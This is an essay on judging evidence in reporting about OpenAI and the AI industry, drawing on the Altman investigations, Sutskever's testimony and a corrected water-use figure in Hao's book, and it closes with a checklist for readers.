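A study like this is much better at finding out what views exist and why people hold them than at measuring how common they are. If 10% of a group would mention an argument, the chance that none of 25 randomly chosen members mentions it is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. If only 2% would mention it, the chance of missing it is about 60%. So 25 interviews should reveal most common arguments, as long as the people who hold them are willing to talk, but miss many rare ones. Readers can also judge an argument without knowing how many people believe it. The claim that a lab gains more from using its computing power for research than from selling it is just as strong whether ten researchers make it or a hundred.

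### Rivalry and money

A claim repeated by dozens of people is still only a rumour unless at least one of them can say how they know it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent more than a year investigating Sam Altman for the *New Yorker*. Farrow told WNYC Studios that he received close to a dozen calls from officials, investors and competitors about lurid allegations about Altman's private life. Many people in the industry treated the allegations as common knowledge. Intermediaries for Elon Musk, some of whom Musk was paying, supplied dossiers. After months of checking, Farrow found no evidence for the most persistent allegation and concluded that it appeared untrue. He thought such stories had distracted people from better-supported complaints about Altman's honesty.

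The better-supported complaints also came partly from rivals. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* investigation drew on Ilya Sutskever's memos and on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) points out that both men later founded AI companies. But they wrote these documents while still at OpenAI, so a wish to help a competing company doesn't easily explain them. Disagreements inside OpenAI might explain them, since Amodei had wanted to run its research.

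Money can influence people who aren't rivals. In 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees signed a letter that helped to bring Altman back. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes an *Atlantic* article, which Karen Hao adapted from *Empire of AI*, as reporting that some employees feared losing the chance to sell millions of dollars' worth of shares. The letter is therefore good evidence that the staff wanted OpenAI to survive, but weaker evidence that they trusted Altman.

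In his deposition, Sutskever said he had not been worried about losing his own shares. When Musk's lawyer asked what they had been worth, Sutskever's lawyer told him not to give a figure. A comment on the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* notes that Sutskever didn't know who was paying his lawyers and assumed it was OpenAI. That is an obvious conflict of interest, though much of what he said was damaging to Altman.

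### Memory and hearsay

Sutskever gave that evidence almost two years after the firing. He could not remember exactly what Adam D'Angelo, one of the independent directors, had said when asking for material against Altman. He recalled talking to Altman about removing Helen Toner from the board, but not the specifics. He also couldn't remember how he had reacted when Toner argued that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission. These gaps prove little about his honesty, because he could have forgotten these things or pretended to.

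A document written at the time doesn't rely on later memory, but it may still contain hearsay. Sutskever's memo included a claim about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. Sutskever heard it from Mira Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The memo included a similar claim about how Greg Brockman had left an earlier employer, which also came from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he hadn't checked with Brockman, he said, "It didn't occur to me." A director who read the memo and then spoke to Murati might have thought two people were confirming the same story, when both versions came from her.

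Most people learn what a witness said from news reports, which adds another step between them and the events. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) suggests he was building a case. Bloomberg reported that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, and in the deposition he said he wrote the memo because the independent directors asked him to. According to a Khaleej Times headline, Murati said that Altman sowed "chaos", while Bloomberg reported that she recalled Musk "creating chaos" among the executives. She may have said both, but someone who read only one report would blame only one of them.

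### Silence and access

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Agreements like this reduce the number of people who criticise a company publicly, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that former staff were content. Those who do speak tend to be unusually determined. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, put most of his family's wealth at risk by refusing to sign. Such critics may hold stronger views than a typical former colleague. When a company drops its agreements, criticism may rise sharply even if nothing inside the company has changed.

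Court testimony can also be incomplete. Sutskever's lawyer stopped him from answering some questions about who had copies of his memo on Brockman. In the version of the deposition posted online, a lawyer asks why the board reinstated Altman, and the text then jumps from page 169 to page 300.

Reporters face a different problem, because a company can decide whom to help. Hao told Mashable that OpenAI promised for months to cooperate with her book and never did. Altman publicly named two other authors with forthcoming books, Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance, but not Hao. An author without access may have to rely more on people who left unhappy, while one with access, like Sebastian Mallaby in his biography of Demis Hassabis, hears the subject's side at length and may come to share it.

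Farrow's case shows how hard it is to judge the effect of access. He and Marantz spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, and Farrow also had personal conversations with him off the record. Farrow told WNYC Studios that he felt "oddly" connected to Altman, and he rejected the harsher view of him as Machiavellian. Farrow may have understood Altman better than people who had never met him. But several of Altman's former colleagues say he is extremely good at making people feel understood, so an outsider can't tell whether Farrow's view came from insight or from Altman's charm.

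The *New Yorker* belongs to Condé Nast, which has a commercial deal with OpenAI. The magazine's editor, David Remnick, acknowledged this on air. The article was very critical of Altman, so there is no obvious sign that the deal softened it.

### Anonymous sources and the author's thesis

The *Atlantic* article's sources, some of them anonymous, vary a great deal in quality. Hao names Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised Sutskever's PhD, as one of her sources for Sutskever's belief that AGI was close. An unnamed researcher who was in the room told her that Sutskever said to new colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." Two more people told her that he often mentioned a bunker. She cites "sources familiar with his thinking" for his loss of faith in Altman.

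Readers could ask Hinton whether he said what is attributed to him, but they can't ask the researcher. Still, the researcher's eyewitness account is fairly strong evidence, since it is supported by two people who had heard similar remarks. A source described as "familiar with his thinking" is much weaker evidence, because the phrase could describe a close friend of Sutskever's, someone repeating office gossip or even Sutskever himself.

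An author's thesis affects which of these stories they include. Hao told Hendrix that she set out to write about the AI industry as a new kind of empire, and only later decided to build the book around OpenAI. The idea came from her reporting since 2019 on AI companies' use of cheap labour and data in poorer countries, which she turned into a 2021 series called *AI Colonialism*. So her thesis was based on evidence, but she already held it when she planned her reporting inside OpenAI. She revised it as she worked, and came to see each company as its own empire rather than the whole industry as one.

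Interviews and inside accounts tend to favour the view that a few people decide what happens, whatever the author believes. C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao's new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes a line about "thousands of subjective choices" made by people with the power to be in the room. One would expect people who were in the room to describe events this way, because they remember arguments, personalities and votes. Interviews capture market pressure only through what people say about it, and an executive who felt forced to act by a competitor may still describe the result as a decision. Readers therefore need other evidence, such as what rival companies did at the same time, to judge how much freedom those people had.

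### One remark in three accounts

The three fullest accounts of Altman's leadership come from Hao, from Farrow and Marantz, and from the 2026 trial of Musk's suit.

| | Hao | Farrow and Marantz | The trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 260, in some 300 interviews, including about 90 from OpenAI and 40 from other AI companies | More than 100 | Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others, with Murati on video |
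| Documents | Correspondence and other papers | Sutskever's memos and Amodei's notes, among others | Emails, messages and private notes that lawyers chose |
| Altman's part | Would not speak to her | More than a dozen conversations | Testified and faced cross-examination |
| Protection against falsehood | Hao's own checks, and corrections after publication | The magazine's fact-checking, which included Altman and intermediaries for Musk | The oath and hostile questioning |
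| Main weakness | Many sources that readers can't identify | Many sources that readers can't identify | Each side tells only what helps it |

Cross-examination is the strongest of these protections, but lawyers use it to win their case. According to Axios, Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility partly with criticism from earlier in his career. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's links to people connected with Anthropic and about an article in which she had praised the company. Both lines of questioning produced facts, but the lawyers had no duty to choose a balanced set.

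The three accounts also overlap. Sutskever's memo was a source for the *New Yorker* and an exhibit in the lawsuit, so both are describing the same document when they describe its contents. The legal case also drew on journalism when Musk's lawyer showed Sutskever a *Wall Street Journal* article by Hagey about the firing and asked him about it.

A remark by Sutskever shows why the overlap matters. In Hao's May 2025 *Atlantic* article, he tells three board members that he doesn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". Speaking on the radio nearly a year later, Marantz quoted him as doubting that Altman should have "his finger on the button". The second report looks like confirmation by another team of reporters.

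Marantz's version of the remark may not be independent of Hao's. If Hao's account of the setting is right, only Sutskever and three directors heard the remark directly, and one of them could have told both teams. A director who had read Hao's article could have remembered the remark in her words, or Marantz could have taken it from Hao. The slight difference in wording doesn't settle whether the two versions are independent, since Marantz was speaking aloud.

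Suppose, for illustration, that a report of Sutskever's remark is four times as likely to appear if he made it as if he didn't, and that a reader starts at even odds. One report raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second, independent report raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. If both reports came from the same director, the second adds nothing and the reader should stay at 80%.

Sutskever's sworn testimony is strong evidence that he thought Altman should be removed, but it doesn't confirm that he used the words about the button. In his deposition, he said he thought the board should dismiss Altman. At the trial, according to The Star, he testified that Altman's behavior was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building AGI safely. He also said that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". His opinion matters more than the quotation for most purposes, but people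 remember the quotation, and it makes him sound more worried about catastrophe than his memo does.

### A thousandfold error

The best-documented mistake in these accounts came from a wrong unit in a government document, not from an anonymous source. In *Empire of AI*, Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could need "more than one thousand times" the water that the whole population consumed, as WIRED (2025) reported. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruist organisation in Washington, questioned the number. Hao and her Chilean collaborator investigated and found that the document had given the town's water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres.

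Hao (2025) published the corrected calculation. According to Google's environmental report, the data centre could draw up to 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. The people of Cerrillos used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019, so the data centre could use about 1.05 times as much water as they did.

A rough check would have caught the mistake. With the units given in the document, about 88,000 people used 5.1 million litres in a year, or 0.16 litres each per day. That is less than a glass of water for drinking, cooking and washing. With the correct units, the figure is about 159 litres a day, which is plausible. Hao accepted that such a check would have prevented the error, and she took full responsibility.

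She had done the work that reporters usually find difficult by going to Chile, interviewing activists who had fought the project for years and working from an official document. But skill at interviewing does not prevent a unit error, and the activists were unlikely to know the town's total consumption. The figure also fitted her argument that AI companies take resources from people with little power, so she may have found it less surprising than she should have. She repeated it in her May 2025 interview with Hendrix.

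The correction didn't end the dispute. Masley's *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* puts the data centre's use at about 0.22 times the town's, while Hao's new figure is almost five times as high. Hao used the maximum Google would be permitted to draw. She argues that any discount would be speculation because the data centre was only a proposal, and that companies sometimes ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked for 48% more at three sites in Spain. Hao's new sentence says the data centre "could use" more water than the population, which is fair as an upper limit, though a reader might easily take it as a forecast.

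Masley belongs to a movement that Hao's book criticises, so he had a motive to look for mistakes, but this didn't matter because anyone could redo the calculation. If Hao had misheard an unnamed OpenAI employee, no outside reader could have shown it. Wrong numbers are much easier to catch than wrong quotations, so the discovery of this error doesn't mean that the numbers in such books are less reliable than the quotations.

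### Treating everything as marketing

People can also be too suspicious. Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask, "But isn't it just marketing?" She thinks many journalists feel burned by cryptocurrency, whose promoters promised to replace the global financial system.

It is reasonable to suspect companies of hype, but a company can have a commercial motive for saying something true. Discounting every statement for hype can also mislead a reader. For example, anyone who assumed that Anthropic's public report exaggerated the acceleration of its research would have been further from the truth than someone who took the report at face value.

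Journalists also feel pressure from one another. Sun says that believing in extinction risk is low status in her profession, and that senior media people have dismissed as shills for Anthropic the reporters on the Tarbell fellowship, a programme for journalists who cover AI. Reporters may therefore play down a danger to win their colleagues' respect.

Sun's remedy is to put the same question to independent experts. When she writes about AI and the economy, she interviews people at the companies and then economists with a wide range of views. She finds that many people with no financial interest share the companies' worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons, so she concludes that those worries are probably not hype. She also tries to speak to every group with a stake in a story. Sometimes she gives Claude a draft and asks whether each group would consider it fair, which she distinguishes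 from flattering. (Claude is a slightly odd choice of referee for stories about Anthropic.)

This is good advice, but independent experts can be hard to find. Many people outside the labs hope to work for one, or have grants from donors who also invested in one. Academics have their own pressures, and one professor told Field and colleagues that in universities, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". When a claim concerns an unreleased model, an outside expert may have nothing to examine, and can then only explain what evidence would support the claim and whether the company has produced it.

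### A checklist for readers

- Whom did the author approach, and how many refused? If a percentage comes from a small share of those invited, work out the lowest and highest values it could have.
- Did the speaker see or hear the event? If not, find out who told them.
- What did the speaker stand to gain or lose when they first made the claim, and what do they stand to gain or lose now?
- Could someone who disagreed have said so without losing money or a job?
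- Do two matching accounts go back to different people or documents?
- Does the number make sense per person and per day?
- What did the author believe before starting, and does the account include anything that doesn't fit?
- Has somebody with no stake in the answer looked at the same evidence?
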